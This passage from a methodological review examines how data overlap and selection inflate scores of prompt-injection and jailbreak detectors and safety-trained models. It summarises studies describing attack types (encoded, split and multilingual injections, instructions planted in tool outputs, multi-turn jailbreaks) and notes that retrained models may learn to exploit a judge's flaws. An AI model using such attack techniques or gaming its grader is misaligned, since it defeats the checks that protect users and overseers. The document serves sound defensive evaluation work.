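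In their main experiment, the examples of failures that the model saw came from a separate pool, so the selection set could affect the result only through the choice of version. With 16 items in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The reported improvement can be almost entirely false when the starting instruction is already good. In four runs on each of two tasks, the reported gains for loops with 16 selection items averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. When GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, started from its own best program and had 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

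Accepting a new version only if it passes McNemar's test may not prevent this. Hu and Tang point out that the test's error rate holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items. A team loses that guarantee if it first picks the best of several candidates or reuses items from round to round. The test also rejected useful changes. On the question-sorting task, the final instructions were 7 to 12 points less accurate than those from simply keeping whatever scored better.

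Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that had played no part in the selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real improvements.

The team wants to use these items to estimate future performance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two scores that are the same only if there was no search: the winner's score on the items used in the search, and the score to expect from running the same search again and using its result on fresh data.

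### The same detector on two splits

Some experiments use the same method throughout and change only how the data are split between training and testing. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a detector based on DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text. The training prompts were artificial, built from a limited stock of task templates, documents and inserted instructions. The detector was 100% accurate in all three runs on a random 10% of the training pool set aside for testing, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

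The stricter test set used new documents, newly worded instructions, and three types of attack absent from training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. A classifier that labelled every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0% on the same set.

Repeated text explains only part of the 24.5-point drop. Akhi gives results by category for a repeat of the experiment, which had nearly the same overall accuracy. Combining these results gives an accuracy of about 95% on the 733 test prompts from categories that were also in training, even though their documents and wording were new. Accuracy was about 45% on the 488 attacks of the three withheld types. New wording therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with the random split, and new types of attack account for most of the rest of the drop.

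A further experiment supports this reading. Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, and accuracy on a test set containing those two types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The detector scored 97.2% on attacks that reused templates from the 24 examples and 97.6% on attacks built from other templates, so it had not just memorised the templates.

Despite this improvement, the detector's accuracy on harmless prompts in unfamiliar encodings fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The added examples included no harmless encoded text, and the detector seems to have learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack. A held-out panel without harmless encoded prompts would not have shown this drop.

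### Leaving out a whole dataset

A random split can also reward a detector for recognising where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, about 105,000 prompts in total. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processed a prompt. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, in which each dataset in turn is used for testing after the detector is trained on all the others.

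Fomin's main measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Six of the datasets came with their own official test sets. These look like held-out panels, but their prompts have the same source as the training prompts. On them the AUC was 0.997, no lower than under cross-validation. The gap in accuracy between the two methods varied greatly between datasets:

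| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so the smallest gaps mean little. The pooled AUC combines scores from separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be on the same scale. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps of 16 points or more.

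One possible reason for the gap is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt from the same activations 89% of the time. However, the gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and the AUC hardly changed. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

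When a detector's training data and the test set come from the same source, that overlap can decide a comparison with another detector. Akhi ran several published detectors on the public deepset test set, which has 60 injection attacks and 56 harmless prompts. The company deepset's own detector, trained on the training split of that dataset, caught 59 of the attacks, while ProtectAI's caught 22. The discordant counts must be either 37 and 0 or 38 and 1, so McNemar's test gives a p-value below one in a billion. Neither detector raised a false alarm on the harmless prompts.

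On Akhi's own test set the order was reversed. ProtectAI's detector was 93.6% accurate and deepset's was 73.0% accurate, because deepset's detector classified 332 of 418 harmless prompts as attacks. Fomin similarly found that a deepset detector wrongly flagged 82% of harmless prompts across the 18 datasets. A paired test on the deepset panel would have been highly significant and would have led most teams to choose the wrong detector.

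### How scores fall as the split gets coarser

A study of software shows the decline in steps. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, used 120 code repositories to predict how soon developers would remove a line of code. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The model and the lines stayed the same while the split changed:

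| How the lines were divided | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit (one batch of changes) or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Training on the past, testing on the following half-year | 0.72 |

The leak came from lines that developers added in the same commit. It didn't involve information from the future, since the model used only facts known when a developer wrote the line. Lines from one commit share their surroundings and tend to have similar outcomes. They are often spread across several files, so a split by file puts some of them in training and others in the test. Prompts from one jailbreak template are related in a similar way, even if no two have the same text.

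The size of the leak depended on the outcome. Concordance fell by only about 0.06 for small local edits between the split by file and the test on later lines, compared with 0.11 for removals. A team can't assume that a leak found in one experiment will have the same effect in another, even with the same data.

A team that can retrain its filter could split the prompts at random, then by template, then by underlying request and then by source, and compare the scores. Gurov treats a steep fall in the score as a warning sign. If the score barely changes, related prompts on both sides of the split are probably not raising it much.

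### Why a lower score is not all overlap

Gurov got the lowest concordance by keeping whole repositories out of training. But that split measures how well the model works on unfamiliar projects, which matters little to a developer who wants predictions about an existing one. Similarly, a company that mostly faces copies of known jailbreaks needs a different test from a company that expects new techniques.

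Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend first deciding what will be new when people use the model, then holding out that unit. Their examples come from medicine. If researchers cut brain recordings from 30 people into 600 segments, they have 30 independent cases for a claim about new patients, not 600. Repeating a random split of the segments many times gives a stable estimate of performance on new segments from the same people, not on new patients. Similarly, for a claim about new jailbreak templates, each template is one independent case, and researchers need to hold out whole templates.

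Scores can also fall when there is no overlap to remove. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of three released prompt-injection detectors on one dataset and kept it fixed on others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. A check found no near-duplicates between the datasets, and the differences between the attacks were enough to lower the scores.

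Sometimes it is hard to say whether related prompts are a leak or a fair source of knowledge. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, the detector recognised 71.1% of the plainly harmful requests in two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. When both were left out, it recognised 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category changed the result by only about 1 point. An audit found no attack in more than one dataset, so AdvBench and HarmBench seem to have helped with each other through similar requests, not copies. Learning from similar requests is useful if future attackers will make them too, but it inflates the result if the team claims to stop a new category of harm.

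A stricter split may also leave less training data, which can itself lower the score. This doesn't seem to have mattered in Akhi's experiment, where a detector trained on a quarter of the data was 76.2% accurate, compared with 75.5% for one trained on all of it. The variety of attacks mattered much more than the number of examples.

### Which kinds of leakage are large

*Leakage* means that test data has influenced a model or the choice of a model. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced different kinds of leakage and measured their effects on 2,047 tabular datasets, each with a yes/no outcome and typically about 1,900 rows. For each kind, Roth compared a correct procedure with one that differed only in the leak.

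| Kind of leakage | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or other preparation of the data using test rows | at most 0.005 |
| Deciding when to stop training by the test score | 0.008 |
| Duplicated rows, at a rate of 10% | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations on the test set | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

The first of these had an effect close to zero, although textbooks often warn against it. Choosing by the test score had a much larger effect, but Roth's two largest figures are probably too high as estimates of inflation. The study compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, and some configurations really are better. On datasets cut to 100,000 rows, where chance has little effect, an advantage of 0.035 remained. The figure for random seeds is also uncertain, because a second experiment in the study found a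 rise of only 0.016 for random forests and none for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed.

Duplicated rows inflate results more for methods that can memorise more. Simple methods such as logistic regression gained little, while decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, gained the most. With 30% duplication, decision trees gained 0.064 more than logistic regression from the same copies, so a leak shared by two methods can still create a difference between them.

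The inflation is largest on small datasets. When Roth cut datasets to 50 rows, choosing among configurations raised the AUC by 0.115 and choosing among seeds raised it by 0.137. At 10,000 rows the figures were 0.039 and 0.005. The mix of datasets changed between the two sizes, which may account for some of the fall, but Hu and Tang found the same pattern with selection sets of 16 and 256 items. A team that picks the best of several defences on a reduced panel is working at the size where the inflation is greatest.

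Roth leaves open whether the ranking holds for text. Prompt collections contain many paraphrases and shared templates, and language models can memorise a great deal, so overlap may matter more for defences than it did for these tables. Random splits can also hide changes over time. On 14 datasets with real dates, training on earlier rows and testing on later ones lowered AUC by 0.023 on average, compared with a random split with the same amount of training data. The effect varied widely and appeared in only 57% of the datasets, but one of the largest drops was in credit card fraud detection. Fraudsters, like people who write jailbreaks, keep changing their methods to avoid detection.

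## Audits of released panels: how overlap is found

To find shared prompts, a team has to compare every held-out prompt with everything used in development. Methods range from a simple lookup to grouping prompts by origin. Broader checks find more distantly related prompts, but they also produce more false matches and need more judgement.

### Identifiers and exact text

The easiest check compares record identifiers, such as row numbers or the labels a benchmark gives its prompts. It needs no threshold, and it can find a prompt that was reworded but kept its old label. It misses identical text that appears under two labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, trained and tested classifiers on separate rows, but some underlying requests appeared in both sets. In a later study, they kept all the material for each request on the same side of the split.

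Comparing the text itself solves this if the wording is identical. The team usually *normalises* the prompts first, by converting them to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces, and then looks for identical strings. This method has no threshold either, but the team has to decide which differences to ignore. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) ignored letter case and variant forms of characters, and found that 12 of the 3,276 requests in one benchmark matched requests in its own training data. The matching requests had generic wording, and none of their answers matched.

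Exact matching misses a copied prompt if someone changes a word or puts the prompt inside a longer text, such as a jailbreak template. Searching the development data for the start of each prompt partly solves this. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched for the first 80 characters of each attack. This method finds copies inside longer texts but misses copies with a different opening.

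### Shared runs of words

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or characters. An n-gram check flags a held-out prompt if at least one of its runs, or more than a set proportion of them, also appears in the development data. It finds copied passages even if the text around them is new.

If n, the length of the runs being compared, is too small, the check matches ordinary language. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a guardrail's training data with six groups of benchmark text, using runs of 1 to 13 words. Short runs overlapped because they were common English, but no group had any overlap at 10 words or more. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a filter for Russian and English, first used runs of four characters. This removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows, so the developers switched to runs of three words.

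If n is too large, the check misses copies of short prompts. Many audits use 13 words, a convention from checks on language models' training data. A 12-word request contains no run of 13 words, so this check would miss even a perfect copy. Many plainly worded attack prompts are about that short, so a team also needs to check for exact matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open language models, uses runs of eight words, gives rare runs more weight, and requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

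A team can test its overlap threshold by planting known copies in the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* did this with test prompts and measured containment, the share of a prompt's word sequences that the scan found in the training data. Full copies scored 1.0, and copies with a fifth of the text removed scored at least 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 should find lightly trimmed copies.

Their scan found overlap for 21.3% of the prompts in one English benchmark, even though they had already tried to remove its prompts from the training data. It also found overlap for 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections, but for only 0.07% of an English translation of the same set. The low figure doesn't show that the English prompts were new to the filter, because a search for shared words can't match a text with its translation.

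### One request in two wordings

A development panel might contain the prompt "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" The held-out panel might contain an attack prompt, "Explain a way to get into the house next door without a key", and a benign prompt, "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" The attack prompt is a reworded request for the same help as the development prompt. The benign prompt is a question from someone who is locked out.

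The *Jaccard index*, a common measure of word overlap, is the number of distinct words that two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The table compares each held-out prompt with the development prompt.

| Check | Attack prompt, same request | Benign prompt, different request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match after normalising | No | No |
| Longest shared run | 1 word | 8 words |
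| Jaccard index | 2/21 = 0.095 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

A cut-off of 0.8 would flag the benign prompt and miss the attack. Lowering it to 0.09 would catch the attack, but also many unrelated prompts that share a couple of common words. Matching runs of four characters would catch the attack because of the shared word "door", but would also catch every other prompt about doors.

Deleting every close match can remove benign prompts that resemble attacks while leaving paraphrased attacks in place. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* rejected a stricter rule because it removed too many benign examples on the same topics as harmful ones.

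### Nearest neighbours in meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. For each held-out prompt, the team finds the most similar development prompt by this measure and flags the pair if their similarity exceeds a cut-off. This can find paraphrases that share few words, but it can also flag different requests on the same topic, such as the two questions about picking locks.

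*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) shows that a word search can miss overlap between datasets. The project needed datasets that didn't overlap so that it could test an attack detector on unfamiliar sources. It accepted a dataset only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a 13-word run with a prompt in another dataset, and at most 5% had a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to one. AdvBench's harmful requests had little 13-word overlap, but about 15% of them reached the similarity cut-off, as did about 10% of HarmBench's.

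The 14 accepted datasets had at most 0.07% overlap on the word check and 0.87% on the embedding check, so the same datasets would have passed with ceilings of 1% instead of 5%. The cut-off of 0.85 matters more than the ceilings, and there is no standard value for it.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a baseline for similarity within safety datasets. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to others at a similarity cut-off of 0.95, far more duplication than in GSM8K. A random split of AdvBench would probably put many near-copies on opposite sides. *StepGuard* (2026) based its baseline on how similar each example in its own training data was to its nearest neighbour there. It also retrained its guardrail without examples whose tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks, and performance did not fall systematically. Retraining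 takes a lot of compute, but unlike a similarity score, it measures whether the overlap affects the result.

If no cut-off is convincing, the team can rank the matches and review the closest ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) did this for two programming benchmarks, checking the 100 most similar training texts for each sampled problem. Standard filters removed few of the duplicates that the review confirmed. One filter, using code embeddings and a cut-off of 0.8, removed only 0.20% of them. The review probably also missed some duplicates that ranked below the top 100.

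### Grouping by origin

Grouping catches the most kinds of overlap because it doesn't depend on prompts resembling each other. The team labels each prompt with its template, source dataset or underlying request, and checks whether any label appears on both sides of the split. This can link paraphrases, translations and encoded versions of one request. The team chooses which kind of group to keep on one side of the split, based on what will be new when people use the defence, and doesn't need to set a similarity threshold.

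Grouping misses any connection that nobody recorded. For example, two datasets with different names may contain prompts copied from the same older collection. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* therefore checked its datasets for similarity before holding out whole sources.

If there are no labels, a team can build groups from similarity scores. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for protein fragments and other biochemical data that could also work for prompts. The method links every pair of items closer than a chosen distance, and items connected by a chain of links form a group. If prompt 1 resembles prompt 2, and prompt 2 resembles prompt 3, all three stay on the same side of the split, even if 1 and 3 look unrelated.

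A loose threshold can chain most of the dataset into one group, which makes a useful split impossible. The method can then divide that group into denser clusters and delete any training item still linked to a test item. Lavertu and colleagues tested the method only on protein fragments, so its performance on prompts is unknown.

### KinyaMed: no shared text, but every phrase shared

In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) set out to build a classifier that would judge the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. A program generated the data by adding openings, time expressions and closing lines to a small set of symptom phrases. The first version had a million rows built from 184 phrases. Jailbreak panels often grow in a similar way.

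One of its splits held out whole families, which were larger groupings of rows. The software's record of the split correctly showed zero exact-text overlap and zero family overlap. But another field in the same record had shown from the start that all 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase that also appeared in training, and nobody had acted on it. The urgency label depended on the phrase, so a model could score well by remembering phrases and ignoring the words around them.

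In the second version, Bayizere kept all the rows for a phrase together. But many medical concepts had one phrase in the patient's voice and another in a carer's, and these could still have ended up on opposite sides of the split. Bayizere counted 61 concepts with both phrases and found that 60 had them in separate groups, but can no longer reproduce this count. In one example, a fever with a rash, the two phrases had a Jaccard index of 0.40, well below the project's cut-off of 0.85.

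Bayizere fixed this by using the authors' own record of which phrases expressed which concept. Bayizere's claim that no similarity rule could have done the same is too strong, because the argument covers shared openings, containment and word overlap, but not embeddings. A Jaccard cut-off of 0.4 would also have joined this pair, though probably many unrelated ones too. A written record is still more reliable because it works however different the wordings are.

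Keeping related rows together also showed that the data contained little independent evidence. A later evaluation set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences.

Bayizere also found that, in the first version, 89.2% of the rows in the family evaluation set appeared word for word in the training data of a different split. Two defences trained on different data therefore need separate audits, because a panel may overlap with the training data of only one of them.

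### A detector's published training data

Liu compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors, only two of which had enough public information about their training data for an audit. One was PIGuard, whose developers had released its training split. Liu searched this split for material from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half.

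| Kind of BIPIA attack | Copies found from the training half | Copies found from the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in text | 65 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Hidden in code | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Among BIPIA's benign material, Liu found copies of 31% of the emails, 22% of the code and 0.3% of the tables.

Training on the half meant for training is normal practice, and no attack from the test half appeared in the training data. But the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks and were placed in similar emails, tables and code. With its threshold set to flag 1% of benign inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA test attacks, the best result of the fifteen. At the same false-alarm rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, it caught 2.1%. A team that searched only for copied attacks would have called the BIPIA test half clean and learned little about how PIGuard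 handles other kinds of input.

All these counts are lower bounds. Liu searched only for exact copies of the first 80 characters of each attack and the first 120 characters of each clean text, ignoring case and spacing. The search could not find paraphrases, new attacks from the same templates, or overlap with training data that the developers had not released.

The same training split contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu put all 62 into product names that a shop's software would return to an agent. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attacks were in the training split and 55.8% of those whose attacks were not, so this overlap did not visibly raise its score. Only nine attacks were missing from the split, so a modest benefit remains possible.

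The other detector Liu audited, from Horizon-Labs, had the best results on both agent benchmarks. Five of its public data sources contained attacks on agents or tools, and Liu searched them and found no text from any of the benchmarks. This result is weaker than the one for PIGuard, because failing to find copies doesn't rule out paraphrases.

### Overlap that the authors disclosed

Some papers report their overlap, so readers don't have to search for it. *TAP* (2026), for instance, included all 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench in its training data and therefore does not treat that benchmark as held out. Overlap can be harmless, as in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), where 300 items match the test set because they are a declared subset of it.

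Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, disclose an overlap that affected their choice of models. Their system attacks a language model, retrains it on the successful attacks, and keeps the best new version for the next round. A new version has to resist more attacks without losing more than 3 percentage points on harmless requests or on following instructions. Some of the prompts used for these decisions came back in the final evaluation:

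| Panel | Prompts in final evaluation | Of these, also used in selection |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 50 (9%) |
| H-CoT (jailbreaks) | 50 | 50 (100%), for some models |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 2,000 | 0 |

The system used H-CoT for selection only when fewer than 5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded before training. Zheng and colleagues took 128 WildJailbreak selection prompts from the training split and used the test split for the final result. They state that the results on the three overlapping panels "are not independent held-out evidence".

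The overlap probably matters less for XSTest and IFEval than for H-CoT, because most of their prompts were not used to select a version. The selection subsets were drawn with a fixed random seed, so the team could identify those prompts and report results on the other 200 XSTest prompts and 491 IFEval prompts. Removing the selection prompts from H-CoT would leave none. The paper correctly describes H-CoT as a kind of attack that was absent from the models' training, but where H-CoT was used for selection, its results had already influenced which version was chosen.

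X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attacks over several turns, gives better evidence because it was not used in training or selection. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. However, the same judge chose the successful attacks for training, scored the attacks used in selection and produced the final success rates, so the models may have learned to exploit the judge's flaws.

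The system's own duplicate check was also narrow. It removed spaces from the start and end of each prompt and then required an exact match, so it would have missed a copy that differed only in capitalization.

### Overlap between tested models and attack builders

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, kept its prompts separate but found a different kind of overlap. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and inside jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they chose the settings that worked best on about 15 development requests, which they left out of the final results.

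They also had a rule against testing any model that had helped build the attacks, because attacks that worked on a model during development could make it look unusually weak. After running the benchmark, they found that they had broken this rule with one model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written prompts for one of the attacks and was also among the eight models tested, in a compressed form with "Turbo" added to its name. It had also been one of three models used to choose the jailbreak settings.

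Maple and colleagues kept the model and the attack in the results and calculated how much difference the attack could make. It supplied about one eleventh of the model's attack prompts. If R is the model's rate of unsafe answers under attack, removing the prompts from that attack could lower it by at most

(1 − R)/10

The drop would be largest if all of those prompts had succeeded. With a rate of 30%, for example, it could be up to 7 percentage points. Maple and colleagues say that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. But their limit covers only the attack that the model helped to write, and the model also influenced the settings of the other attacks.

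Comparing prompts could not have found this overlap. For the next version, before running any tests, they plan to check candidates against a list of every model used to build attacks or judge answers. They will match the underlying model rather than the provider's name for it.

### What a text search cannot settle

Searching for overlap requires access to the development data, which most developers don't release. Liu had to rely on brief public descriptions for thirteen of the fifteen detectors. Maple and colleagues took their harmful requests from a public set of about 12,000, so any of the tested models could have trained on them. They keep the finished attack prompts secret and intend to use private requests in future.

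Published data may not be the data a developer used. *ReMaRL* (2026) found a close copy of a test problem in a public programming dataset, and the released code for one training method would not have removed it. But the paper notes that this doesn't establish which rows went into the published training runs. It also set aside 156 suspicious rows as a precaution, but some were uncertain matches or common exercises, so the number of real leaks is smaller or unknown.

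An audit also covers only the benchmarks it was designed for. The developers of *K2-Horizon* searched their training data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 they report results on. Anyone testing the models on the other 190 needs to consider the matches that remain in the training data.

A search for copied text cannot show whether people made development decisions after seeing a panel's results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a filter whose developers used three panels to decide which changes to keep, and did not record how often they consulted them. They reserved a fourth panel of 156 Russian dialogues before development began and scored the finished filter on it once. The filter wrongly flagged 56% of the safe replies in this panel, compared with 4% and 19% in two of the development panels.

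Repeated decisions based on the development panels may explain part of that gap. But the reserved replies were role-play responses to jailbreak attempts, an unusual kind of text that may have been harder to classify. The developers also left the reserved panel out of their final overlap scan, so they don't know how much of it remained in the training data.

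## Studies of reduced panels: selection, overlap checks and what a small panel can show

A team that can't run a full benchmark has to decide how many prompts to keep and which ones. Most research on this question aims to reproduce a model's score on the full benchmark from a small part of it. A panel that does this well may still be bad at comparing two defences. How a team picks its prompts can also bias the comparison or bring development prompts back into the final panel.

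### Random and stratified panels

The simplest method is to draw prompts at random from the full list. It needs no earlier results, and the usual formulas for standard errors and sample sizes apply directly. In a *stratified* draw, the team divides the benchmark into categories, such as types of harm, and draws at random within each one. Taking the same share of every category keeps the benchmark's mix. Taking the same number from every category gives small categories enough prompts for a result of their own, but the team then has to weight each category by its original size to estimate the overall attack success rate.

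Stratifying prevents the panel from getting too many prompts from an easy category by chance. This probably helps a paired comparison less than it helps a single score, because pairing already removes much of that variation.

In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) studied panel size rather than item choice. They started with seven language models' results on every question of four tests. For each candidate size, they drew 10,000 random panels and recorded each panel's largest error across the seven models' scores. They stopped enlarging the panel when another step lowered the 95th percentile of that error by less than 1 percentage point. The resulting panels had 250 to 1,500 questions, 54% to 89% fewer than the full tests. They compared random, stratified and clustered draws of that size on three of the tests, and the methods had almost the same average error, between 0.85 and 1.59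 points.

The largest error for any of the seven models was 2.62 points. For a compressed model that was not used to set the size, the error on one test was 8.17 points. A size that suits the calibration models may therefore be too small for a system that behaves differently.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to work out which questions tell them most about a student. Applied to safety, it treats each model as a student, each prompt as a question and each safe response as a correct answer. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a safe response as

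P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's overall safety, d is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. (Difficulty is usually written b, but d avoids a clash with the discordant count.) When θ equals d, the probability is 50%. Discrimination sets how quickly it changes from there. For a model one unit safer than the prompt's difficulty, the probability is 88% if a is 2 and only 62% if a is 0.5.

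Software estimates all three quantities from a table of many models' results on many prompts. The amount that a prompt reveals about a model's safety is its *information*:

a² × P × (1 − P)

A prompt that nearly every model handles, or nearly every model fails, provides little information. When θ equals d, a prompt with a discrimination of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5.

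One way to use this is to build a fixed panel of prompts that are informative across the whole range of models. Spagliardi and colleagues built some of their fixed panels by taking prompts in turn from four bands of difficulty to cover the range. Another way is to use an adaptive test, which chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier responses, as some computerised school exams do.

Adaptive tests use the fewest prompts, but they are unsuitable for McNemar's test because they give different prompts to different systems. Two defences tested this way may share few prompts, and only shared prompts form pairs, so a paired comparison needs a fixed panel.

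Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They split the models at random 20 times, each time using 75% to choose prompts and the rest to test the choice. For each panel size, they also drew 100 random sets of prompts, with the same number from each benchmark as in the chosen panel. They found that the benchmarks measured roughly three separate things, and built a fixed panel of 25 prompts for each of the three. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on the held-out models.

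| What the panel measures | Error with 25 chosen prompts | Error with 25 random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Harm that depends on context | 0.065 | 0.067 |

The chosen prompts did better in all three cases, but the last difference was tiny. Adaptive testing had a larger advantage at very small sizes. With ten prompts, its error was 18–34% lower than random selection's on three of the benchmarks. By 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. On a combined score for all eight benchmarks, the fixed panel beat random selection from 10 to 50 prompts but did worse at larger sizes.

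Detecting small differences between selection methods also requires a paired comparison. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) studied how to choose whole benchmarks and compared all methods on the same splits of models, because the difference between good methods was often smaller than the variation in a single method's results across splits.

Some of the prompts chosen as most discriminating only look that way by chance. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The same problem arises when the best of several defences is picked by scores on a small panel.

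Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model had the same outcome, leaving 5,067 of 5,255. This makes sense for ranking existing models, because those prompts give no information about how the models differ. But a new defence could fail on a prompt that every earlier model handled safely, for instance if a long system prompt distracts the model, and the reduced panel would not contain that prompt.

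### Keeping prompts whose outcome is likely to change

Only discordant pairs affect McNemar's test, so a team might keep only the prompts most likely to produce them. To test this idea, Kübler and colleagues ran their original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, which they chose so that about 20% of outcomes would change each time. They then removed the 5,604 questions whose outcome never changed and counted how many of the changes caused by compression remained.

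| Compressed version | Changed outcomes on all questions | Changed outcomes kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| Working memory (the KV cache) stored in 8 bits | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

The question counts in the first version of the paper do not add up. Removing 5,604 questions from 12,032 leaves 6,428, but the paper reports 6,807 and uses that number for its percentages. The difference of 379 questions doesn't affect the main finding, because a random panel of 6,807 questions would have kept only about 57% of the changed outcomes.

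More importantly, the paper doesn't divide the remaining changed outcomes into losses and gains. The removed questions were those the original model always got right, which can only become losses, or always got wrong, which can only become gains. If compression mostly damages answers that used to be reliable, trimming removes more losses than gains, and the trimmed panel understates the damage.

The team would also have to test more than 20 compressed versions before the trimming saved more responses than it required. Ten runs of 12,032 questions come to 120,320 responses, while each later test saves about 5,200 to 5,600.

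The method suits small changes to a model better than it suits defences. It would drop attacks that succeed in all ten undefended runs, even though a good filter should stop these attacks. To compare two filters, a team would do better to keep prompts on which earlier filters disagreed.

### Why a close comparison takes more prompts than a score

With 100 random prompts and a true attack success rate of 15%, the measured rate will usually be within 7 percentage points of the true rate. That is enough to tell a fairly strong defence from a weak one. Distinguishing two defences with rates of 15% and 12% requires far more precision, because the gap between them is much smaller than either rate. If their outcomes differ on 10% of prompts, the sample-size formula gives about 860 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

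Many successes of reduced panels come from comparing systems that are far apart in performance. Spagliardi and colleagues judged a panel by how well it reproduced the ranking of ten held-out models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. Their fixed panels exceeded 0.90 with 80% to 99.8% fewer prompts. But a panel would still score 0.94 if it got five close comparisons wrong by swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down to ninth and tenth.

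The results from Das and colleagues include such a swap. Two models scored 65.39% and 65.27% on the full MMLU test, and 65.00% and 66.47% on a panel of 1,500 questions. Both panel scores are close to the full scores, but the order is reversed and the gap is more than ten times as large.

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found the smallest difference in accuracy at which a panel ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. They did this for each selection method and panel size, using results from several hundred models on four benchmarks, and repeated the selection 50 times with different models and questions.

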